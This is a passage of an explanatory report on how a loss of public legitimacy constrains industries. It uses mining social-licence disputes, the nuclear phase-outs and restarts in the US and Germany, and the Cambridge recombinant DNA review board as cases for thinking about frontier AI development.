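# How loss of public legitimacy could redirect or constrain frontier AI development

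## What public legitimacy is and how an industry loses it

Public legitimacy is the widespread belief that an industry or company is entitled to do what it does, whether or not the law allows it. A company that holds every permit it needs can still lack legitimacy, and it may then face a backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition that hinders an industry through protest, voting, lawsuits, boycotts or refusal of permits. Backlash has closed mines and changed the development of nuclear power in Germany and genetically modified crops in Europe. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face it too.

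AI companies have a short history, so much of the evidence on how backlash affects an industry has to come from older ones. Mining is a useful place to start because a mine cannot move, its neighbours may live beside it for decades, and researchers have estimated the financial cost of the disputes that follow. Mining companies also popularised the term "social licence to operate", which most people now use for public acceptance of an industry.

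### Three kinds of legitimacy

Organisation theorists usually treat legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation is desirable, proper or appropriate. Legitimacy gives an organisation a reserve of support, and people more readily believe accusations of negligence or uselessness against an organisation that lacks it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy by what the perception is based on.

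Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the people judging. A programmer grants it to an AI company because its model saves an afternoon's work, and a town council grants it to a data centre because of the tax revenue. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, regardless of who benefits. A novelist might use a chatbot every day and still believe that its developer was wrong to train it on her books. An activity has cognitive legitimacy when it is familiar enough that people understand it and take it for granted. Spam filters have this kind, since almost nobody asks whether an email provider should be allowed to run machine learning on incoming mail. A company that promises to build a machine more intelligent than any human lacks it, because most people have no settled idea of what such a machine would be.

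The novelist's case shows that heavy use of a product is weak evidence of consent to the company behind it. Use shows pragmatic legitimacy at most, which can disappear when the benefit does. Moral legitimacy is harder to create, because a better offer can win over a self-interested critic but does little to persuade someone who thinks the activity is wrong.

### The social licence to operate

A social licence to operate is a community's continuing acceptance of a project that affects it, as distinct from the project's legal permits. It is narrower than public legitimacy. People who live near a mine may accept it while the wider public opposes it, or the reverse.

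The phrase "social license to operate" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold producer Placer Dome, who used it with World Bank officials in 1997. The year before, a dam holding mine waste had failed at one of Placer Dome's operations in the Philippines, sending toxic mud into a river and burying a village. An American opinion poll that same year ranked mining last among 24 industries, below tobacco.

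Cooney did not coin the phrase. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in a doctoral thesis examined in November 1995, a Shell director's speech of June 1996 and an Australian banker's remarks that August. All three used it as though it were already well known. The shorter "licence to operate", with the same meaning, appears 14 times in the 1995 final report of an inquiry into the future of business by the Royal Society of Arts in London. Mark Goyder, who ran that inquiry, told Vanclay that he had probably heard the idea in 1992 from a former BP managing director, who described it as current in the extractive industries. So the phrase may have come from mining and oil, as people thought, but some years earlier. Wider use came later, with fewer than ten news articles a year mentioning social licence up to 2002 and more than 2,000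 in 2016.

Two consultants to the mining industry, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, turned the phrase into a scale in 2011. At the bottom, the community withholds or withdraws its licence. Above that comes acceptance, which a company reaches once people think it plays by the local rules. Approval requires credibility as well: people believe the company's promises, typically after formal negotiation over who will do what. At the top is what Thomson and Boutilier called psychological identification, where trust runs so deep that residents regard the project as partly their own. ("Legitimacy" on this scale is only the first threshold, a narrower use of the word than Suchman's.)

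One criticism of the idea of a social licence is that it is vague. Stuart, Bond and colleagues compared several dozen accounts of the concept in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (2023) and concluded that researchers don't agree on what a social licence is or how a company gets one. It is unclear who counts as a stakeholder, how many must agree, and what happens when they disagree. According to IM Mining's *Do mining companies have a ‘social licence’ to operate?* (2014), the public policy analyst Sara Bice said that Australian mining companies' claims to hold such a licence are misleading because no law defines it.

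A more serious complaint is that the idea serves companies. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe it as an industry response to opposition that is meant to keep projects viable, and fault it for offering no programme of cooperation with the communities that mining affects. Stuart and colleagues describe companies that define the licence so that it is easy to claim, by confining the issues to the immediate locality, marginalising dissenters and managing their own reputations. Poor or divided communities fare worst, because they can reject a project outright and still lack the power to stop it.

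In Canada the objection has been the opposite one. *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada*, a white paper on energy regulation, warns that a group can use the threat of a veto to extract payments out of proportion to a project's effects on it. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) goes further and calls social licence a threat to the rule of law, because it denies the validity of decisions made through properly authorised legal processes.

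Both sets of critics may be right, but about different places. A community's refusal can be worthless or work as a veto, depending on how much power the community has, and the phrase "social licence" obscures that difference. Vanclay defends the term only as a metaphor. He argues that communities grant the licence, companies cannot award it to themselves, and nobody should try to measure it. He also cautions that although protest shows a licence is missing, a lack of protest does not show that anyone granted one. That caution applies well beyond mining, since people who have never demonstrated against an AI company may never have had an occasion to refuse.

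### Cobre Panamá

The Cobre Panamá copper mine shows how quickly a very large project can lose legitimacy. First Quantum Minerals, a Canadian company, owns the mine and ran it under a contract with the Panamanian state. Before it closed, the mine produced an estimated 1% to 1.5% of the world's mined copper. In 2023, large numbers of Panamanians protested against the mine, objecting to its environmental effects and to the terms of the contract, including how much tax the company would pay. The Supreme Court then ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the mine shut that November.

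It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the mine's closure. BNN Bloomberg's *Panama commission recommends reopening First Quantum mine* (2026) reports that the government closed the mine after protests by local residents. The Straits Times' *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine* (2026) attributes the closure to both the protests and the court order. But the court ruled on constitutional grounds, and it might have ruled the same way without the protests. Stuart and colleagues acknowledge that operations can halt for reasons unrelated to a social licence. The years since the closure are easier to interpret. If the legal defect had been the only obstacle, the government could have drafted a better contract and reopened the mine. Panama left it idle for three years, which suggests that public opposition was at least part of the reason.

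In June 2026, an audit that the government had commissioned from the inspection company SGS gave the mine an overall score of 88% for compliance with environmental, legal and operational requirements. Two sources then told reporters that a government commission would propose restarting the mine in partnership with the state, according to Newsroom Panama's *Sources Say that the Panama Government will Recommend a Copper Mine Restart* (2026). The recommendation released on 30 September was instead for a temporary restart, to allow "an orderly closure at no cost to the nation". First Quantum's shares fell 31% that day.

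On 16 November President José Raúl Mulino announced formal negotiations. Newsroom Panama's *The Cobre Panamá Mine* (2026) lists his conditions, which give a fair idea of what the protests had changed. Panama would own the minerals, and no agreement would amount to a mining concession. Independent overseers would monitor the operation, and the company would have to pay for a final closure plan with no possibility of extension. The public would be consulted before anyone signed. The two sides were to hold their first official meeting on 23 November, and the government stressed that no decision was imminent.

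The closure was expensive. First Quantum estimates that Panama lost $3.5 billion and that a restart could create 6,000 direct jobs and 30,000 indirect ones, but the company has an incentive to overstate these figures because it is negotiating to get its mine back.

### What conflict costs a mining company

Better evidence on cost comes from research across many projects. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) is based on 45 confidential interviews, mostly with finance, legal and sustainability staff at mining, oil and gas companies, and an analysis of 50 cases of prolonged or escalated conflict around mines. The researchers also surveyed 97 informed observers in Peru and did fieldwork there on how companies and the government respond to conflict.

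Interviewees mentioned delay more often than any other cost. They estimated that a large mine with capital spending of US$3–5 billion loses roughly US$20 million in net present value for each week of delay, because income that arrives later is worth less today. The researchers checked this against public accounts for one Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added US$750 million in costs, or about the same amount per week. Even a small disruption can be expensive. At one operation, a conflict that shut down a few power lines stopped all work, costing US$750,000 a day.

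Some costs are never itemized. One company assumed that managers of mines and other assets would spend 5% of their working week on relations with outsiders, but found that managers at a subsidiary in one Asia-Pacific country spent between 35% and 50%. Another company reviewed about a dozen projects, scaled up the results, and attributed more than US$6 billion in costs over two years to "non-technical" risks, which include permit delays and national politics as well as local conflict.

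Of the 50 conflicts, 25 involved a blockade, 21 at least one death, and 15 the suspension or abandonment of the project. The researchers chose cases that had already escalated, partly because good information existed or because they had worked there themselves, so the last figure does not mean that opposition has a 30% chance of stopping a mine. The weekly cost of delay is better supported because it comes from more than one source.

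A disproportionate share of the conflicts that ended in suspension or abandonment happened during feasibility studies or construction. At that point the company has spent less, the project earns nothing yet, and the government has less revenue to lose. Companies that face conflict early tend to withdraw or redesign the project, while those that face it later are more likely to adjust the design or pay for social programmes, which compensate for harm without reducing it. The Cobre Panamá mine is an exception, because it was shut while in full production. If the pattern holds for AI, opposition to a new project should have the most effect before the developer has spent the money.

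The second finding is that costs alone may not reform a company, because some companies learn to budget for conflict. One project included a 50% margin in its construction costs to cover delays from community opposition. Franks and colleagues warn that better accounting of this sort can leave the causes of a dispute unaddressed.

### How lost legitimacy reaches a company

Public disapproval affects a company only when people or institutions act on it. The main routes are permits, legislation, courts, customers, staff and investors.

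The most direct way an industry suffers from lost legitimacy is by losing permits. In 2010 the Indian government revoked the environmental permits for a bauxite mine at Lanjigarh, in the state of Orissa, after long protests over Indigenous rights and land. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, quotes a veteran of Australian mining as saying that a company without broad local support will not get its legal licence either. Courts can also block a project that regulators would allow, on grounds far from the original grievance, as in Panama, or hand the decision back to the public. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the Lanjigarh mine could go ahead only if the village councils in the area agreed, and all 12 refused.

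Stuart and colleagues point out that protest against one company can make it politically convenient to impose stricter legislation on a whole industry, so that well-behaved firms face tighter rules because of how others acted. Chemical companies understood this early. Vanclay quotes Simon de Bree, president of the European chemical industry's trade body, complaining in 1996 that the industry's poor public image made it hard to find land and obtain permits, and made governments more willing to tax it.

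Customers can boycott only companies they know about. Dorothy Thornton, Robert Kagan and Neil Gunningham found that social pressure had little effect on the environmental decisions of small American trucking firms, which few people notice. A company with a famous consumer chatbot is much more exposed to such pressure. Staff also feel public disapproval and may object or leave, while potential recruits may decline to join. In the early 1990s, the British chemical company ICI set up a community team on Teesside whose stated aims included employee morale as well as protecting the firm's licence to operate.

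Investors often react after a loss of legitimacy has already affected a company in some other way. Shares in Vedanta, the parent company of the Lanjigarh project, fell about 10% when the government revoked the permits. Investors and analysts may also act on a forecast. Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the Australian energy company AGL by 2.9% to allow for the risk that local opposition to a gas project would delay approvals.

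### Real targets, symbolic targets and five outcomes

None of this tells us whether the opponents were right. An industry can lose legitimacy over a grave danger or over a small one, and people do not fear risks in proportion to their size. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Is the alleged harm as large as claimed?
2. Does the thing opposed cause it?
3. Would the remedy reduce it?

Opposition has a real target when the thing opposed causes substantial harm that the demanded remedy would reduce. Quellaveco, an Anglo American copper project in southern Peru, is close to a textbook example. Highland farmers feared losing their water, and the plans included permanently diverting the region's main river. Protests halted investment until a newly elected regional government brought the parties together. The company then agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the river after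 mining ended. Franks and colleagues expected these changes to reduce many of the risks.

A symbolic target stands for a wider grievance but contributes little to the harm people are complaining about. Suppose that office workers who fear losing their jobs to AI block a data centre in their county. The developer builds it two states away, where the models run just as well, and the workers' jobs are as exposed as before. If the same people had objected to the noise of the cooling fans, the data centre would have been a real target. Whether a target is symbolic therefore depends on the complaint. People often oppose what they can reach, so choosing a symbolic target does not make their grievance foolish.

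Mining disputes often mix the two. In the 50 cases that Franks and colleagues studied, the parties most often raised environmental issues, especially pollution and access to water. The underlying grievances concerned who received the benefits, differences of culture and custom, and poor consultation. A company that fixes the water problems may still leave these grievances unresolved.

The Cobre Panamá protesters had reason to target the contract in their complaint about money and sovereignty. It set the terms they thought unfair, and striking it down made new terms possible, though people will go on disagreeing about how bad the old deal was. The environmental complaint is harder to judge. A compliance score of 88% does not suggest that the mine ignored the rules, but a mine can obey the rules and still do serious damage. Stopping production did not settle the environmental question either,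 because the site still needs an orderly closure and the commission's plan for that begins with more mining.

Whatever its target, backlash can stop an activity, delay it, make it more expensive, move it elsewhere, or change how it is done. The owners of the Tambogrande project in Peru abandoned it and wrote off US$59.3 million in 2003. Three of these effects combined at Quellaveco, where the decision was postponed, the design changed, and the estimated cost rose from US$3.3 billion to US$5 billion. At Cobre Panamá, backlash and the court together stopped production. If the talks succeed, mining will resume there on different terms after a long delay.

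Displacement, in which an opposed activity moves to another place or company or takes a less visible form, is the easiest outcome to overlook because it looks like a victory locally. The villages around Lanjigarh kept the mine out, but the refinery it was meant to supply had to get its ore elsewhere.

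## Nuclear power in the United States and Germany

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a whole technology, rather than a single mine or company, losing public consent. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and Germany built reactors that eventually supplied about a quarter of its electricity. After 1979, the United States went more than thirty years without issuing a construction permit for a new reactor. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

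Protests and a frightening accident explain the decline of nuclear power well in Germany but much less well in the United States, where utilities had begun cancelling reactors for financial reasons before the accident at Three Mile Island. People often give the same explanation for both countries. Anyone who uses the American case to predict what a backlash could do to AI will probably overestimate the effect.

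### Licensing fights, Three Mile Island and Shoreham

Opponents of American reactors first fought them in licensing hearings. A utility needed one federal permit to build a plant and another to run it, and residents and environmental groups could contest both. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case, which concerned a plant in Maryland, that the regulator had to weigh environmental damage independently. This gave opponents many more grounds for objection. Later in the decade many of them began protesting at construction sites, and in 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people occupying the site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The movement drew people from the left and the right, some of whom had previously campaigned against nuclear weapons.

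On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and federal agencies estimated that people nearby received, on average, a smaller dose than from a chest X-ray. The accident did far more harm to the industry's credibility, because the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Earlier events had also hurt its credibility, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the defection of three former General Electric engineers to anti-nuclear groups.

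The accident also gave opponents a new way to stop a plant. From 1980 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required an emergency plan for the surrounding area before a reactor could run at full power, and it expected local government to help write the plan. The Long Island Lighting Company was then building a reactor at Shoreham, on a long, crowded island east of New York City. In 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that residents could not evacuate safely, and it refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

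The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power. The NRC eventually relaxed its rule so that a utility could offer its own plan, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full licence. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion, against an original estimate of under $100 million, and it never sold any electricity commercially. Long Islanders paid much of the cost through their bills.

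Conflict is most likely to stop a mining project before the company has spent much, but the Shoreham nuclear plant was stopped after its owner had spent heavily. Its opponents won because they controlled something the owner needed. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, whose evacuation zone crossed the state line, but failed. One of the two reactors planned at Seabrook opened in 1990.

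### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The dates suggest that protest did not end American reactor building, despite the example of Shoreham. Of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40% came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

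Koomey and Hultman thought the most important change was in electricity demand. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, demand grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. A utility could start a reactor that would take most of a decade to build and be fairly sure of selling its output. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%, at which demand would take more than twenty years to double. Many utilities kept building in the hope that the old rate would return. Utilities normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required, but the national margin reached 35% by 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

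Interest rates rose at the same time, reaching about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that borrows billions years before it earns anything. The industry had also hurt itself by starting construction of some plants with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 federal law opened electricity generation to independent producers, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

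The accident did add delays and costs for plants already under construction. The fastest reactor builds started between 1966 and 1972 took about five years. The minimum was much longer for reactors started in 1973 and 1974, which were far enough along in 1979 for new safety rules to force expensive changes. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive. They also note that costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without a comparable accident.

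Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in a draft paper. They argue that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet, and that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But they start from the old official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, and utilities had given up on anything like that before the accident. The death toll is better read as the result of not building the fleet, whatever the reason, than of the accident itself.

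Cancellations before 1979 show that the Three Mile Island accident didn't start the decline, but they don't rule out public opposition as a cause. Opponents were active in licensing hearings throughout the 1970s and may have raised costs there, though those costs are hard to separate from the cost of safety itself. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* describes the relationship between safety and cost as the central tension in the industry's history. When a regulator orders a utility to add a backup pump, the expense might result from public pressure, or it might be part of what a safe reactor always cost. Slow demand and expensive borrowing probably ended the orders, while opposition made the decline steeper and decided the fate of particular plants.

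### Wyhl and the German phase-out

The German anti-nuclear movement won its founding victory at Wyhl, four years before Three Mile Island. The state government of Baden-Württemberg had approved a reactor in the village, which lies in the wine country of the upper Rhine. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the local climate and damage their grapes. In February 1975, a day after work began, several hundred people occupied the site, and police removed them with water cannon. A few days later, around 28,000 people retook the site, and some stayed for most of the year.

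The opponents of the Wyhl plant lost their legal case after a decade. Germany's highest administrative court upheld the permit in 1985, but, as at Shoreham, legal approval was not enough for the project to go ahead. The state government had already shelved it, and it was never built.

Protest spread to other sites and helped build the Green party, which made opposition to nuclear power one of its founding causes. In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine reached much of Germany and widened public concern. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as junior partners of the Social Democrats. Over the next two years that government banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out of the existing ones, which the industry expected to be complete around 2022.

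Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition then postponed the date into the 2030s. The extension had barely taken effect when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. An estimated 250,000 Germans demonstrated in the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline. By May the government had decided to close all 17 reactors by 2022. The last three ran a few months longer because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies, and they shut on 15 April 2023.

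The economics of German reactors had not changed when the Fukushima disaster happened in March 2011. The reactors were cheap to run, and their owners wanted to keep them. Germany is therefore a much better test than the United States of what public opposition can do. Opponents succeeded in closing a profitable industry, although they needed the Greens in parliament and a disaster abroad to do it.

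### What the phase-out cost

Estimating the effects of the closures requires knowing how much German power stations would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of plant output to predict how much each plant generates given demand, fuel prices, the weather and the availability of other plants. They then ran the model twice for the years 2010 to 2017, once with actual conditions and once assuming that the closed reactors were still operating at 80% of capacity, which left less demand for the other plants to meet. The difference between the runs is their estimate of the effect of the closures.

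On average, the phase-out removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with most of the rest coming from lignite, a dirtier form of coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%, and wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9%. The researchers put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of it came from deaths from air pollution, which they estimated at over 1,100 a year.

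The death toll is the least certain of these numbers. Jarvis and colleagues estimated it by combining each plant's reported emissions with earlier research on how such emissions affect health. As a check, they also used readings from air pollution monitors near the plants, which gave annual mortality damage of $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. At the $7.9 million they assign to a life, the lower figure implies about 540 deaths a year. They prefer the higher figure because the monitor-based estimate covers fewer pollutants and counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

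In 2022 Jarvis and colleagues published a revised version that lowered the estimated cost to €3–8 billion a year. The revision uses data up to 2019 and, as Deschenes explains in *Out of phase*, allows for the possibility that the closures sped up investment in renewables. It still concludes that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile.

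A rough calculation supports this, though by a smaller margin than the first version suggested. One estimate puts the cost of Fukushima as high as $750 billion. For avoided accidents to offset even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would have to cause an accident that costly about once every 220 years. The world's reactors have had two such disasters in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every thousand years.

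The energy analyst Amory Lovins disputes the claim that coal replaced nuclear power. Between 2010 and 2019, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by 65.6 terawatt-hours and its fossil output by 93.6, while renewable output grew by 139. These figures are compatible with the study by Jarvis and colleagues, because Lovins compares Germany with its own past, while the study compares it with a Germany that kept its reactors. Coal declined, but it could have declined faster with the reactors running. The remaining dispute is over how quickly renewables would have grown without the phase-out. Germany raised its 2020 renewables target from 30% to 35% of electricity after deciding to close the reactors, so the phase-out may have caused part of the growth.

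Comparisons of deaths per unit of electricity support the same conclusion. In a 2007 review for *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power less than 0.1. The German results imply a similar death rate for coal. Jarvis and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the extra deaths to hard coal, or about 30 for each additional terawatt-hour. Using high estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll would raise the nuclear figure several times over, but it would still be far below coal's. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that closing every US reactor could cause 5,200 additional pollution deaths in a single year, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*.

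Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests this is because a nuclear accident is visible and memorable, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular chimney. The phase-out also met little resistance because the companies best placed to fight it, the four that owned the reactors, owned coal plants as well. It raised operating profits at hard coal plants by 64%, which offset some of their losses.

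### Companies that policed each other

In the United States, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did more to improve safety inside nuclear plants than to close them. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects and grades every American nuclear plant, though no law required them to. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes the accident as the industry's first significant wake-up call and says it exposed problems in hardware, procedures, training and attitudes to safety.

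In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains why nuclear utilities paid for inspectors to criticise them. After Three Mile Island, every utility understood that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and considers it remarkably effective.

Reactor owners also had a financial stake in each other's safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney thinks this was the real motive behind INPO, and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

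INPO borrows staff from other utilities for its inspection teams, so the inspectors know how a control room works. James Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran the institute, attributes its success partly to its access to chief executives, who attend the debriefings and sit on its board. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which can affect the plant's insurance rates. It keeps the details confidential, and supporters think this makes managers more candid.

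American reactors run far more reliably than they did in the late 1970s, when the fleet produced only around 60% of what it could have. Between 2007 and 2014, typical plants were available about 91% of the time. Reliability and safety tend to go together in a well-run plant, but they aren't the same. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate, because the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience in the same years.

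David Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, notes that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a declining plant falls below INPO's first. If INPO could enforce its standards, he argues, it would correct the decline before the plant broke federal rules. It failed to do so at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum also cites failures at the Palo Verde and D. C. Cook plants.

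Self-policing probably led to better-run plants, but it also left the public less able to check how they were run. After the accident, the NRC commissioned research on how to judge a utility's management, but the industry resisted management inspections. In the mid-1980s the commission deferred to INPO instead, according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022).

As with nuclear utilities, a disaster at one frontier AI company would damage the others. But American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant safely. They also insured each other. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers, and no comparable insurance scheme makes them pay for a rival's accident.

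### Reopening reactors for data centres

Support for nuclear power has since recovered. Gallup found 44% of Americans in favour of it in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Even in Germany, an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59% against closing the last reactors, eight years after the survey in which 81% had backed the phase-out. Between the two surveys, Russia invaded Ukraine and energy bills rose sharply.

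In the United States, the owners of three closed plants are trying to restart them, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began. All three plants closed largely because their power was too expensive, as the Associated Press explains in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Two now have contracts with technology companies willing to pay extra for carbon-free electricity to power data centres, which also face local opposition.

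One of the three is on Three Mile Island. The plant's undamaged first reactor stayed shut for six years after the accident, then restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. In September the NRC found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold in Iowa should follow by early 2029 and has a 25-year contract to supply Google, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026).

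Palisades in Michigan is furthest along, but it is not generating power yet. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August and stopped in September, when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. The NRC let Holtec retrieve the assembly, and the restart continued despite findings about the plant's safety work environment (Combs, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026). By 30 November Holtec had loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the reactor vessel (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Tests of the safety systems come next. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that such plants were designed for the weather of the 1970s and that their owners are not spending enough to make them safe.

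The restarts are further evidence that money explains much of the American decline, since a buyer willing to pay a higher price was enough to reverse part of it. They also show that whether a plant can reopen when opinion changes depends on how far it has been dismantled. Holtec had begun dismantling Palisades but had done nothing irreversible, whereas Shoreham can no longer be reopened.

### Real danger, costly remedy

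A reactor accident can be catastrophic, as Chernobyl showed, but nuclear power has killed far fewer people than most opponents feared, and Three Mile Island did little or no measurable damage to health. The German movement still had a real target, because reactors cause the danger it opposed and closing one ends the risk of a meltdown there, although its existing waste remains. So did the people of Suffolk County, whose crowded island would be hard to evacuate. For protesters who most feared nuclear war, a civilian power station was closer to a symbolic target, because closing it would not remove any warheads.

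Germany also shows a weakness in the third question. Closing the reactors reduced the harm that people complained of, but the coal power that replaced them caused a larger one. Judging a remedy therefore requires asking what will replace the thing it removes. If Germany had closed its coal plants before its reactors, the anti-nuclear movement might have achieved the same goal with far fewer deaths.

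Backlash stopped the reactors at Wyhl and Shoreham and eventually the whole German fleet. In the United States, it probably delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive. Together with the accident, it also changed how utilities ran their existing plants. Power stations in neighbouring countries replaced part of Germany's lost nuclear output, and German coal plants replaced a larger part, which exposed people living near them to more air pollution.

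## Recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Germans argued over nuclear power for almost fifty years, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, settled a dispute over recombinant DNA, another frightening technology, in about seven months. The city asked a group of residents with no experience of the research to judge whether it was safe. They recommended letting it go ahead under local safety rules, and Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology. Recent attempts to give the public a say over AI resemble the Cambridge board in many ways, with the large difference that AI work does not have to wait for the public's answer, as the research in Cambridge did.

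### The scientists' own pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, was working to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew what would happen if such bacteria escaped. Biologists at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public, and the next year Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* calling for a voluntary pause on some experiments, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

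The pause was partly self-protection. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, questions how representative the Asilomar meeting was, pointing out that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend.

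The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biological research, then wrote guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory restricts who can enter and keeps its air pressure low, so air flows in rather than out.

### The hearings and the moratorium

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local weekly published an exposé. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, which turned out to be the day the NIH released its guidelines.

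The hearing was crowded and theatrical. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and one city official came dressed as the American flag, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who didn't know the scientists' abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the exchange.

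After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Less dangerous work could continue. The council also voted to set up a review board and later extended the moratorium until the board finished.

### A board of laypeople

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members, approaching residents from different occupations and neighbourhoods. In a letter to the council for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two alternatives. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. A panel of scientists could follow the technical arguments, but the dispute had started among scientists, and Sullivan doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones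 without a settled view. He also saw a problem with letting people with an interest in the experiments control them.

The board's members included a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who ran a business and later chaired the board. One member was a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, so the board was "lay" only in that nobody on it had done biological research.

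Sullivan gave the members the NIH guidelines and extensive material from both sides. They could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports. They met twice a week for four months and heard the two sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist, hosted them at the university and explained its researchers' plans.

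In January 1977, the board presented its unanimous verdict that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who wanted to proceed prevailed because the existing data favoured them and because they had the more polished argument. The second reason is less reassuring, since a well-funded side can usually produce a polished argument whether or not it is right.

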